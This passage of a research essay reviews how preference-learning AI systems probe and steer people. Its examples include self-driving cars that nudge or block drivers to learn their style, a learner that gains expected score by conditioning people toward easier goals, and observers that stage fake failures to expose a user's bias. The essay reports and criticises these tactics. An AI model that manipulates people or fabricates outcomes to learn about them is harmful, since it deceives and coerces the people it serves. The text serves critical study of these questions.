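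Removing the reward for steering people doesn't stop the car from steering them either. The companion paper found that the car also merges in front of people to reach its own goal faster. It doesn't need a reward for changing a driver's speed, because a driver who brakes leaves a gap it can use. A designer could prevent this by removing the car's model of human reactions, but then the car couldn't plan a probe and would drive less efficiently. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) found that a car that predicts people's reactions is more efficient than one that treats them as moving obstacles.

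The strong claim, that the power to learn people's values is also the power to manipulate them, is close to true here if "manipulate" means "steer". If manipulation has to undermine someone's reasoning, information or autonomy, whether the claim holds depends on the manoeuvre. A car that blocks two lanes removes options in plain view, and the other driver can still reason well about the lane that is left. This looks more like coercion, especially when the other driver complies to avoid a crash. A car that backs up to let someone cross truthfully signals that the way is clear.

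The nudge is harder to judge. Edging over is an honest request if the car will merge once the driver makes room, but it misleads the driver about where the car is going if the car has no use for the lane and is only testing reactions. The model can't represent this difference because it assumes the driver already knows the car's plan.

Some probes help the driver being probed. In one of the dissertation's simulations, the car had to find out whether a driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane. It slowed down and moved over to make room, since only a driver who wanted to merge would then start to do so. The driver completed the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the car's reward did not include helping the driver.

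### When a probe changes the driver

Sadigh and colleagues assume that φ stays fixed throughout the interaction, which they acknowledge is a limitation. People may change on their own, and a defensive driver may become more aggressive because the car keeps probing.

The belief update would handle such a change badly. Suppose the car assigns a 99% probability to a driver being defensive, and each pushy reaction is four times as likely from an aggressive driver as from a defensive one. If the driver loses patience and turns aggressive, it takes four pushy reactions, each a close encounter with a misjudged driver, before "aggressive" becomes the likelier state. Even then, the update would imply that the driver had been aggressive all along, because the car's model doesn't include the possibility that the probing made them aggressive.

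Drivers could also learn what the nudges are for. Someone who has noticed that self-driving cars back off when ignored has a good reason not to brake. With only two states to choose from, the car would probably classify this person as distracted. It would then give way, which is safe but rewards the driver for ignoring it. Sadigh's dissertation acknowledges that the model of human reactions would not work well in adversarial situations.

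The researchers didn't test whether people would accept being part of these experiments, and they note that drivers might not always react well. Acceptance matters more for the uses they propose beyond traffic. They expect that a robot sharing control with a person could deliberately commit to one goal to see whether the person objects. For example, an assistive arm might reach for the wrong cup. Its user would presumably tolerate this once or twice but would be infuriated if it happened all day, and asking the user would often be easier.

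### Later work on probing and influence

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) combines probing and steering in a single procedure. To probe a driver, the car looks for the action that would most change its current belief about them. It alternates five seconds of probing with five seconds of watching until that belief settles, then uses the result to steer the driver. The same function predicts the driver's reactions at both stages.

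In one simulation, a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second is stuck behind the car, which is going at 20. If the car only watches, it estimates that the driver wants to go at 19.86, because it never sees them go faster. The car itself causes the behaviour it mistakes for a preference, so it influences the driver even without probing. If the car probes, its estimate is 23.56. This is above the researchers' threshold of 23 for drivers who belong in the faster lane, so the car brakes to block the driver until they change lanes. The driver ends up going 20% faster.

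Better knowledge can also make steering gentler. In another simulation, the car opens a gap so that the driver behind can merge. The probing car estimated that the driver needed about 48 metres, while the watching car estimated 109 and had to slow down more. With the better estimate, the driver had to accelerate and brake 14% less in total, and the surrounding traffic 38% less. This is a reason to avoid rules that limit what a system may learn about people but still allow it to influence them, because a system that knows less may push harder than it needs to.

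Wang and colleagues measured these effects on traffic, but not effects on drivers' dispositions. The study had no human participants. It simulated drivers using a standard car-following formula with fixed settings, so nothing the car did could have made them more aggressive.

Sadigh later made influence a design goal. Sadigh's overview *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car that leads while the human driver follows, to make traffic safer and more efficient. It also describes a pricing scheme that learns how passengers of a self-driving taxi service trade price against delay, then sets fares so that their choices relieve congestion.

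Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, object to models in which one car leads and the other only reacts, because such models can encourage aggressive driving. They model a lane change as a two-way exchange. A "pride" term rewards drivers for making their own intentions clear, and an "inquiry" term rewards them for finding out how determined the other driver is not to give way. They fitted the model to 40 lane changes from recordings of real traffic. On scenes held back for testing, the model's predictions of where drivers who had to change lanes would be after three seconds were off by 1.46 metres on average. The error rose to 1.57 metres without the inquiry term and 1.59 without the pride term, which is modest evidence that people also probe and signal to one another. The weight on inquiry averaged close to zero but varied widely, so some drivers seem to seek this information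 while others avoid it.

How a designer measures information can affect safety. Li and colleagues replaced the average information gain with a version that underweighted how unlikely extreme reactions were, and the model's choices led to a collision in one of the lane changes. They suggest that this version encourages more aggressive probing.

The researchers also put ten people, in pairs, in linked simulators and asked them about trust and the other driver's road rage. Higher ratings of road rage correlated with less clear communication. But both cars had human drivers, and the researchers did not vary how much anyone probed, so the answers can't show whether probing makes people angry.

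The people inside a self-driving car may react to it as well. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers vehicles that talk to their drivers, explain manoeuvres and prepare them to take over, adjusting to each response. Feng argues that such a vehicle helps shape the behaviour it observes, so whether earlier findings about attention and trust still apply depends on how the vehicle elicits that behaviour. Feng would judge progress by whether drivers understand the vehicle, rely on it appropriately and can take over in time.

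Those measures would not show whether a nudge had made the driver in the next lane more aggressive. To find out, researchers could assess people's driving style before and after a series of probes, and compare them with people who drove the same route beside a car that never probed.

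## Staged failures that reveal a user's bias

Sadigh's car modeled a distracted driver as someone who minds crashing less, which treats an error as a value. An observer can just as easily mistake a value for an error. Someone who keeps going back to a disappointing restaurant may like something about it that the observer has missed, or may be bad at noticing disappointment. To test whether someone is bad at noticing disappointment, Biechy and colleagues propose that the observer make an option fail on purpose and watch whether the person gives it up.

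### Values and errors in the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns R into behaviour, including the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

Many pairs of p and R give the same result. The café drinker who buys tea whenever the surcharge is below 2.5 may like tea that much more than coffee and choose well. They may instead have the opposite values, disliking tea and enjoying high prices, and always pick whatever is worst for them. Or they may care about nothing and follow a fixed rule about when to order tea. All three explanations predict the same order at every price, so varying the surcharge can't distinguish them. Amin and Singh could resolve their ambiguity by changing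 the environment only because they assumed people choose optimally.

Without an assumption about the planner, every possible reward function fits the behaviour. Whatever a learner does when it acts on its guess, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under at least one of these reward functions.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help here. The drinker who cares about nothing is simple to describe, because the program needs only the behaviour and a reward of zero. Describing the drinker with opposite values takes two extra minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner.

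They also argue that the true explanation is more complex than these odd ones because it has to include many details about human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This step is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to describe it could be to describe the values and biases that produce it. Even then, the true explanation would be only slightly shorter than its rivals, and the argument about minus signs would still hold.

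People often agree when they judge one another's values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions, and that an AI system would need some too. Examining a person's internal reasoning might also help. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and believe her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that his hand is better. The steps of her reasoning would show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knew what each step referred to.

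The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to recognise. A system might show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the product and conclude they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. Applying this test requires knowing the reward function. The test also has no neutral starting point, so a system also overrides someone's reward function if it could make them more rational but doesn't.

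A learner that is uncertain what someone wants can even have a higher expected score if it overrides their goal. Suppose it is 99% sure of the goal, and the person can score at most 0.5 on it. The learner could condition them to pursue something easier, on which they would score 1, while their score on the original goal fell to 0.498. If the learner gives a 1% chance to the theory that people really want whatever it conditions them to pursue, conditioning has an expected score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.498, or about 0.503, which is higher than the expected score for leaving the person alone.

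A learner that starts with some assumptions about people's errors can use those errors as evidence. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrational behavior can reveal more about a person's reward function than rational behavior does, provided the learner models the irrationality correctly. Learners can also try to infer what errors people make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this in simulations with five kinds of bias. It generally worked better than assuming people were optimal or randomly noisy, although assuming optimality worked better in some cases.

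### A user who misreads their own results

Another approach is to fix the values and look for errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a serving player whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. If we know the reward and assume some limits on what the player might believe, the player's choices can reveal those beliefs. Biechy and colleagues do something similar. Their users all want successes, so the study tests whether they perceive their successes and failures accurately, rather than recovering an unknown reward function.

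The setting is a multi-armed bandit. For example, a user has lunch at one of several stalls every day. Each stall has a fixed chance of serving a good meal, which the user doesn't know and has to learn by eating there.

The user chooses by Thompson sampling. They keep a belief about each stall, written Beta(a, b), where a goes up by one after a good meal and b after a bad one. The mean of this belief is a/(a + b), so a user at Beta(5, 1) puts the chance of a good meal at about 83%. Every day the user draws a random number from each belief and goes to the stall with the highest number. Draws vary widely for stalls the user knows little about, which leads them to explore, and vary less as the user gains experience.

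Biechy and colleagues define two biases. A user with a static bias perceives a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v, whatever they expected beforehand. A user with confirmation bias notices every good meal, but notices a bad one with probability at most C(1 − m)ᵖ, where m is the success rate they expect. If C is 1 and p is 2, someone who expects good meals half the time notices at most one bad meal in four, while someone who expects them 90% of the time notices at most one in a hundred.

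Confirmation bias can therefore reinforce itself, because a user who overlooks bad meals becomes more confident and then overlooks even more. In one simulation, users began with a good opinion of an option that succeeded 50% of the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 got stuck on the worse option, and their confidence in it rose towards certainty. Measured against always choosing the best option, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

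### Why choices alone do not expose a static bias

The observer in this study sees which stall the user picks but not how the meal turns out. Biechy and colleagues argue that a deployed system often can't see real outcomes, and that relying on the user's own reports might reinforce the bias.

Suppose four stalls serve good meals 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time, and the user has a static bias with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15. At the first stall, the user perceives a good meal with probability 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.27. The probabilities for the other stalls are 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. Now suppose an unbiased user visits four stalls that actually serve good meals 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time.

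The proof follows the two users day by day. They start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of picking any given stall. Whichever stall they pick, they have the same chance of recording a good meal. Their updated beliefs therefore have the same probabilities, and so do their choices the next day. Repeating this for each day shows that any given sequence of choices is as likely from one user as from the other. An observer that calls the biased user biased 70% of the time therefore also calls the unbiased user biased 70% of the time.

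The simulations gave the same result. Biechy and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on records of up to 800 choices and estimated the best possible decision rule. All of them identified the biased users with an accuracy of 0.500, the same as guessing.

A static bias can reverse someone's apparent preferences. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, a stall that serves good meals 20% of the time seems good 70% of the time, while one that serves them 60% of the time seems good only 50% of the time. The user will tend to settle on the worse stall and look just like an accurate judge who has found the better one.

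All this depends on the observer not knowing how good the stalls are. When the researchers gave a simulated observer the outcomes as well as the choices, its estimates became more accurate without any intervention.

### Making an option fail on purpose

To expose confirmation bias, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. In the coercive version, it also forces the user to keep choosing that option for a set number of rounds, then lets them choose freely. The user should then abandon the option unless they are biased.

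Suppose the user starts at Beta(5, 1) and has 16 bad meals in a row. An unbiased user ends up at Beta(5, 17) and expects a good meal 23% of the time, so the other stalls look better. A user biased enough to record every bad meal as good ends up at Beta(21, 1) and expects a good meal 95% of the time.

In the non-coercive version, the observer makes the option fail whenever the user picks it, but never forces a choice. An unbiased user can therefore end the failures by choosing something else.

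In the main simulation, the difference between biased and unbiased users' behaviour reached 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 16 rounds with the coercive method and 27 with the non-coercive one. A difference of that size is enough to classify 95% of users correctly if half of them are biased. The theorem for the coercive method guarantees it only after 260 rounds. An unbiased user suffered 16.1 forced failures on average under the coercive method and 9.6 under the non-coercive one. A biased user fares worse under the non-coercive method, because staying with the option means a failure in nearly all of the 27 rounds.

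The theorems leave several gaps:

| User's bias | Watching choices alone | Staging failures |
|---|---|---|
| Static, never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0) | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Static, sometimes mistakes a failure for a success (v > 0) | Cannot detect it | Breaks the exact match, but with no guarantee of how quickly |
| Confirmation bias | Open question | Detects it if the bias is strong enough |

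Staged failures don't reveal a static bias with v = 0, because users with this bias perceive every bad meal correctly and miss only some of the good ones. They therefore see a staged failure just as an unbiased user would. A run of guaranteed good meals would look different to them, since they would miss some, but Biechy and colleagues analyse only failures.

### Whether the test would work on people

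Biechy and colleagues tested no human subjects, and their simulated users were extremely biased. In the main simulation, C was 0.01, so a user at Beta(5, 1) would notice the first failure about one time in 3,600. For the same starting point and accuracy, the theorem covers only users who would notice it less than about one time in 390.

The test still worked on somewhat weaker biases. With C at 3, where the user notices the first failure one time in twelve, the non-coercive method reached the target in 34 rounds. With C at 4, where the user notices it one time in nine, the non-coercive method did not reach the target in 600 rounds, while the coercive method took 24.

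The researchers also had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the user. It reported failures as successes most often when it expected to succeed 83% of the time, and even then it misreported only 35% of them. It therefore acknowledged about two in three failures at that level of confidence. At the same level, the non-coercive test had already failed on simulated users who noticed one failure in nine. As an observer, Qwen3-4B did no better than chance when it saw only the choices, but its accuracy reached 68% when it also saw a log of the coercive interventions.

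People show a milder version of this bias. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had 20 people choose repeatedly between pairs of symbols that won or lost points. They learned more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones. Even in the more biased half of the group, a disappointing result had roughly a seventh of the effect of a pleasing one.

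Forcing people's choices may remove the bias. The French university ENS summarises four experiments with about a hundred people in *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020). Participants gave extra weight to good news only when it followed a free choice, and weighed good and bad news equally when the experimenters had imposed the choice. If that holds more widely, a biased person could learn normally during a coercive test and leave the failing option, just as an unbiased person would.

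People may also stay with a failing option out of habit. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, showed that habit can look like biased learning when a model leaves out the tendency to repeat choices, and they proposed a model that includes both. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, then found that even a model of this type shows a bias in simulated people who have only the habit. When they reanalysed ten experiments with a stricter test, some reported biases were no longer supported, but the evidence for a bias across the studies remained significant. The staged-failure test has no category for habit, so it would classify someone who always eats at the same stall out of habit as biased.

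Finding a bias doesn't show that removing it would help. In the simulations that ENS describes, agents with confirmation bias did better than agents without it. Palminteri and colleagues found that the bias hurt people mainly when the better option became the worse one, because the more biased participants were slower to switch.

### What honest evidence could achieve

Staged failures mislead the people they test. The bad meal is real, but the observer spoiled it, so it isn't evidence about the stall's quality. An unbiased user leaves the test with a false belief about what may be the best stall, and a biased user leaves even more overconfident. The tea drinker could at least see the surcharge, but a staged failure works by giving the user misleading evidence. That makes it a form of manipulation, even if the observer only wants to learn.

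Biechy and colleagues think that forcing even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use, and write that "fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited". They would limit tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can check the counter-evidence.

Palminteri and colleagues' second experiment suggests a form that honest counter-evidence could take. Another 20 people saw the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. They learned more from the rejected option when it did badly than when it did well, which showed that they favoured news that confirmed their choice over good news in general. They also chose the better option more often than the first group, so the true information that revealed their bias seems to have helped them too.

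But the experimenters knew every outcome, and an observer that knows the outcomes can often detect a bias just by comparing them with the person's choices. An observer that doesn't know them has no honest counter-evidence to offer, but it can stage a failure to create an outcome it is sure of. Banning staged failures would therefore sacrifice little knowledge about lunch stalls, because a system could look up other customers' experiences. It would sacrifice more where outcomes are hard to check, such as whether a career suits someone, which is also where people would find it hardest to spot a fabricated failure.

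Honest evidence can't reveal a user's bias towards an option while that option really is the best, because biased and unbiased users are both right to stay with it. But the bias does the user little harm until the option gets worse. Honest evidence can also be manipulative, since an observer could mislead someone by showing them real failures and leaving out the successes.

### People who are still learning

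People sometimes choose badly at first because they are still finding out what they like, not because they have a lasting bias. For example, someone might try several film genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer such a person's reward function from their choices.

How much the observer can learn about a person's values depends on how the person explores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by predicting that their latest choice is their favourite. But it may never learn anything else about their values. Someone who picks thrillers from the start and never tries anything else might love only thrillers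 or like every genre equally.

The observer learns more from someone who still sometimes chooses lesser options. Suppose a person picks each genre with a probability proportional to exp(β × the reward they expect from it), where β measures how consistently they choose. Suppose also that their expectations become accurate over time. If β is 1 and they watch three times as many thrillers as comedies, the observer can infer that thrillers are worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks as the choices accumulate, if the observer knows β and the person learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option.

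The assumption that mistakes fade fails when users have confirmation bias. In Biechy and colleagues' simulation, the biased users' average loss levelled off at about 0.3 per round, so an observer that copied their latest choice would have kept recommending inferior options.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the person as well as watching. Staging failures would be a particularly harmful way to act, because people with little experience give each new result more weight. Under the same Beta rule, three staged failures would lower a newcomer's expected chance of success from 50% to 20%, but that of someone at Beta(50, 10) only from 83% to 79%.

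## Training annotators to answer as the algorithm assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught annotators, the people whose judgements train an AI system, to answer questions in the way an algorithm expects. When a learner's model of people is wrong, designers usually try to improve the model rather than change the people. If this training works as intended, it influences people in a way that makes their values easier to learn without changing those values.

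### How comparisons become a reward function

An annotator sees two options, such as two replies from a chatbot or two short clips of a robot, and picks one. The usual algorithm, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, gives each option a score and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the scores are equal, the annotator picks A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the annotator picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, 99% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the scores to make the observed answers as probable as possible.

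This leaves open what the score of a clip consists of. Most researchers assume it is the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the clip. An alternative is regret, which measures how much the choices in the clip cost compared with the best possible choices. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the most that someone could still earn from a given position. Lower regret is better.

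Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which a delivery van loses 1 for every move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, so the most it can earn is 44. One path takes it three moves away from the goal and picks up the only coin, while the other takes it three moves towards the goal.

| | Path to the coin | Path towards the goal |
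|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − 39 = 5 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Although they want the same things, an annotator who judges by partial return picks the coin path 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret picks the path towards the goal 99% of the time.

If the annotator judges by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the annotator picks the second path 99% of the time and the algorithm infers that its three moves earned 5 more than the moves towards the coin, when they earned 1 less. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The algorithm learns to score each action by how far it falls short of the best action available. Those scores can produce good driving in the same town, but they mix what the annotator wants with the layout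 of the streets. If someone closed a road, the scores would still favour driving down it.

People seem to judge more by regret than by partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the delivery game. The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for a coin flip, so neither model predicts individual answers well.

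Knox and colleagues also prove that the best behaviour can always be learned from unlimited answers based on regret, but not always from answers based on partial return. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the partial return of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no answer changes. But the van would then gain 1 per move instead of losing 1, so its best plan would be to drive around forever without reaching the goal.

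Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose a gamble wins w or loses 10 with equal probability, and refusing it earns nothing. An annotator who always picks the better outcome will rank winning above refusing and refusing above losing, whether w is 9 or 11. Only an annotator who judges the decision to gamble, rather than its outcome, would reveal whether the gamble is worth taking.

### Three ways to change the answers

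Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues began every experiment by teaching people the rules and payoffs of the game. They then tried three ways of getting people to judge by a chosen rule.

The simplest method was to display each path's partial return or regret next to it. This requires knowing the true reward function, which would make annotators unnecessary, so the researchers treat the method as a proof of concept.

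The second was training. People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised on three sets of six pairs, with feedback on the last two sets. The researchers also told them how not to choose. For example, they told people learning partial return to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later.

The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage answers based on partial return. Others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage answers based on regret.

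The table gives the share of answers that matched the target rule. The significance tests compare how probable each group's answers are under the target model. "Change in expected return" is a third rule, which scores a path by how it turned out, including luck.

| Method | Target rule | People (treated/control) | Matching answers, control → treated | Significant shift? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
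| Display | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Display | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
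| Rewording | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| Rewording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
| Rewording, game with chance | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

The researchers judged a learned reward by how often the best behaviour under it was close to the best under the true reward. They compared these results by eye, without significance tests. They did run significance tests on people's answers, but treated each answer as independent, although each person in the smaller experiments gave up to 50. One or two unusual people could therefore have affected a group's result.

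Training people on partial return changed their answers as intended but made the learned reward worse. The likely cause is the problem with constants. The researchers had mostly picked pairs of paths at random, and too few showed the van reaching the goal early. The algorithm needs such pairs to learn that a shorter trip is better, and learning improved when the researchers added 50 computer-generated answers about them. Training people to answer as a model assumes is of little use if even answers that fit the model perfectly don't reveal what people want.

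Training people to answer by regret did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the participants were tired. Those trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Their answers also had less room to improve, since 73% of the control group's answers already matched regret. The reward learned from their answers still improved, which is odd if the answers fit the regret model no better. With ten people per group, the improvement may have been chance.

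In the game with chance, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers reworded the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. The new wording significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead. A designer can therefore influence people's answers without being able to predict the direction of the shift.

### Whether the values stayed the same

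Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed only people's answers, not their reward function. Their design makes this plausible but hardly tests it, because they had taught participants the reward function as a list of payoffs. They excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test, in which the full-credit answer about the game's goal was "to maximize profit". They also excluded anyone who preferred a path where the van hit a sheep, the worst outcome in the game, to one where it didn't. These exclusions removed 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment. They make sense for checking answers against a known reward, but they would also have removed anyone who actually wanted to explore the town or hit sheep.

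The experiments therefore show that people can use different rules to turn the same values into answers. Nobody measured people's own values before or afterwards, so the experiments can't show how training would affect them.

The training experiment also changed the final question. The control group said which path they preferred, while people trained on partial return said which had "the highest score so far". Someone can answer that second question correctly while preferring the other path. When asked how often they agreed that a higher score so far made a path better, people trained on partial return averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People trained on regret averaged 6.3 on the equivalent question about regret. Training on partial return seems to have produced answers that people only partly endorsed.

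Applying the method to people's own values would be harder. Feedback on practice answers requires an answer key, and nobody has one for what a person cares about. Learning a rule for judging options could also change what someone cares about. Annotators who learn to ignore long-term effects when they compare career advice might still care about the long term but leave it out of their answers, or they might start to care about it less. Researchers could tell which by comparing annotators' real choices before and after training with those of an untrained group.

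People may sometimes have no settled value to preserve. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, or answer without having one. In one dataset, the same annotator rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though this figure comes from only three pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

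One proposal is that a genuine preference should stay stable over time, survive rewording, fit the person's related attitudes and predict what they do. Training could make these tests less useful, because an annotator who has learned a rule can apply it consistently over time and across wordings, whether or not it reflects their values. The hardest test to pass by following a rule would be predicting behaviour outside the annotation task.

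### Questions that people can answer

A designer can also adapt the questions to what the person can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to move. If the robot chooses questions only to halve the range of possible speeds, it may ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would halve the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart.

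Amin and Singh's greedy rule could safely do the same because they assumed that people always pick the better option, however small the difference. Once people can make mistakes, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues criticise absurdly makes a choice between two identical options the best question to ask.

They choose questions by information gain instead, much as Sadigh's car chose its manoeuvres:

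information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to both answers, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. For 4.9 against 5.1, the user is close to guessing, so their uncertainty is also about 1 bit and the robot gains almost no information. For 2 against 8, a user who gives the answer that fits their taste 95% of the time has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, so the robot gains 0.71 bits. The robot stops asking when the burden of even the best question on the user would outweigh the value of its information.

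Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions, so the easier questions did not make the robot learn less about people.

Even this method involved some influence. Before the questions, the researchers asked participants to rank the task's features to encourage consistent answers. The robot also needs a model of the user to work out which questions are easy, so an inaccurate model could lead it to ask the wrong ones.

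### Asking about things that have not happened

A learner can also ask about situations that it could otherwise study only by creating them. In the café, the owner could ask whether the drinker would still order tea at each surcharge. The owner would learn as much from accurate answers as from the real surcharges. The drinker would lose nothing and wouldn't acquire a taste for coffee by drinking it, but if the act of choosing affects tastes, answering might too.

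Reddy, Dragan and colleagues automated this approach in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). Their system invents sequences of events, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The system includes sequences whose labels it cannot predict confidently, as well as some it predicts the user will like or dislike. In a simulated navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe state and then never entered one. Systems that collected labels only for behaviour from the training environment did not learn about any unsafe states, and failed 75% of the time.

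The users were simulated too, so the result shows how much accurate answers help, but not how accurately people would answer. The most informative questions may be the hardest to answer accurately. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a runaway train that the user can divert onto another track. Two people with different moral theories may agree whenever one of the tracks is empty, so the system has to ask about a case with people on both tracks. Most people have never faced that choice and may invent an answer on the spot. The system can favour more realistic questions, but if it favours them too strongly, it misses the unusual cases that would tell people apart.

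Hypothetical questions can't replace every intervention. A user with confirmation bias would probably say, sincerely, that they would abandon a lunch stall after 16 bad meals. Their bias keeps them from noticing bad meals, so a question that describes the meals as bad won't reveal it. But when people know their values and can apply them to an imagined case, asking can provide much of the information that an experiment would, with far less effect on their lives.

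### When the question supplies the preference

Some software now prompts people to want things they hadn't thought of. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that generates a small app on request and marks parts of it with questions, alternative layouts or empty slots. Twelve people used it for three tasks each and responded to 139 of the 330 marks. They said that 63% of the preferences they rated had not been on their minds until they saw the mark.

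This could mean that the marks helped people discover what they wanted or that the marks created the wish. Asking people where a preference came from can't settle which is true. One participant said that without the alternatives they would probably have been satisfied with the original. People also responded more often to prominent marks (50%) than to subtler ones (37%).

Leaving the marks out would also influence what people request, by making the designer's choices look final. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, some people said a polished design discouraged them from considering changes, and one said a rougher version would have looked easier to change.

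The choice of questions can distort the result even if every answer is honest. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores fits people's answers, the usual algorithm finds the closest fit, giving more weight to the pairs that annotators compare most often. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 75% of the time. This could happen if each comparison draws attention to a different feature. If the learner asks about all three pairs equally often, it gives all three options the same score. If it never asks annotators to compare A and C, it ranks A first and C last, and predicts that they would choose A over C 90% of the time, when they would actually do so 25% of the time. Asking about the missing pair could reveal the error, but a learner that benefits from ranking A first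 has an incentive not to ask.

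## Experiments on whether choosing changes preferences

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study asked for features after seeing prompts, and nobody could tell whether the prompts had uncovered those wishes or created them. Psychologists have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. People who choose between two things tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the other lower. The choice may have changed their preferences or only revealed the ones they already had.

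### Brehm's experiment

The dispute goes back to Jack Brehm's *Postdecision changes in the desirability of alternatives*, published in 1956. Brehm had 225 female students rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of them then chose one of two products as payment. Brehm tied up the box with string, put it with the student's belongings and asked her to rate all eight products again. (The students didn't get to keep the products, which two or three of them resented.)

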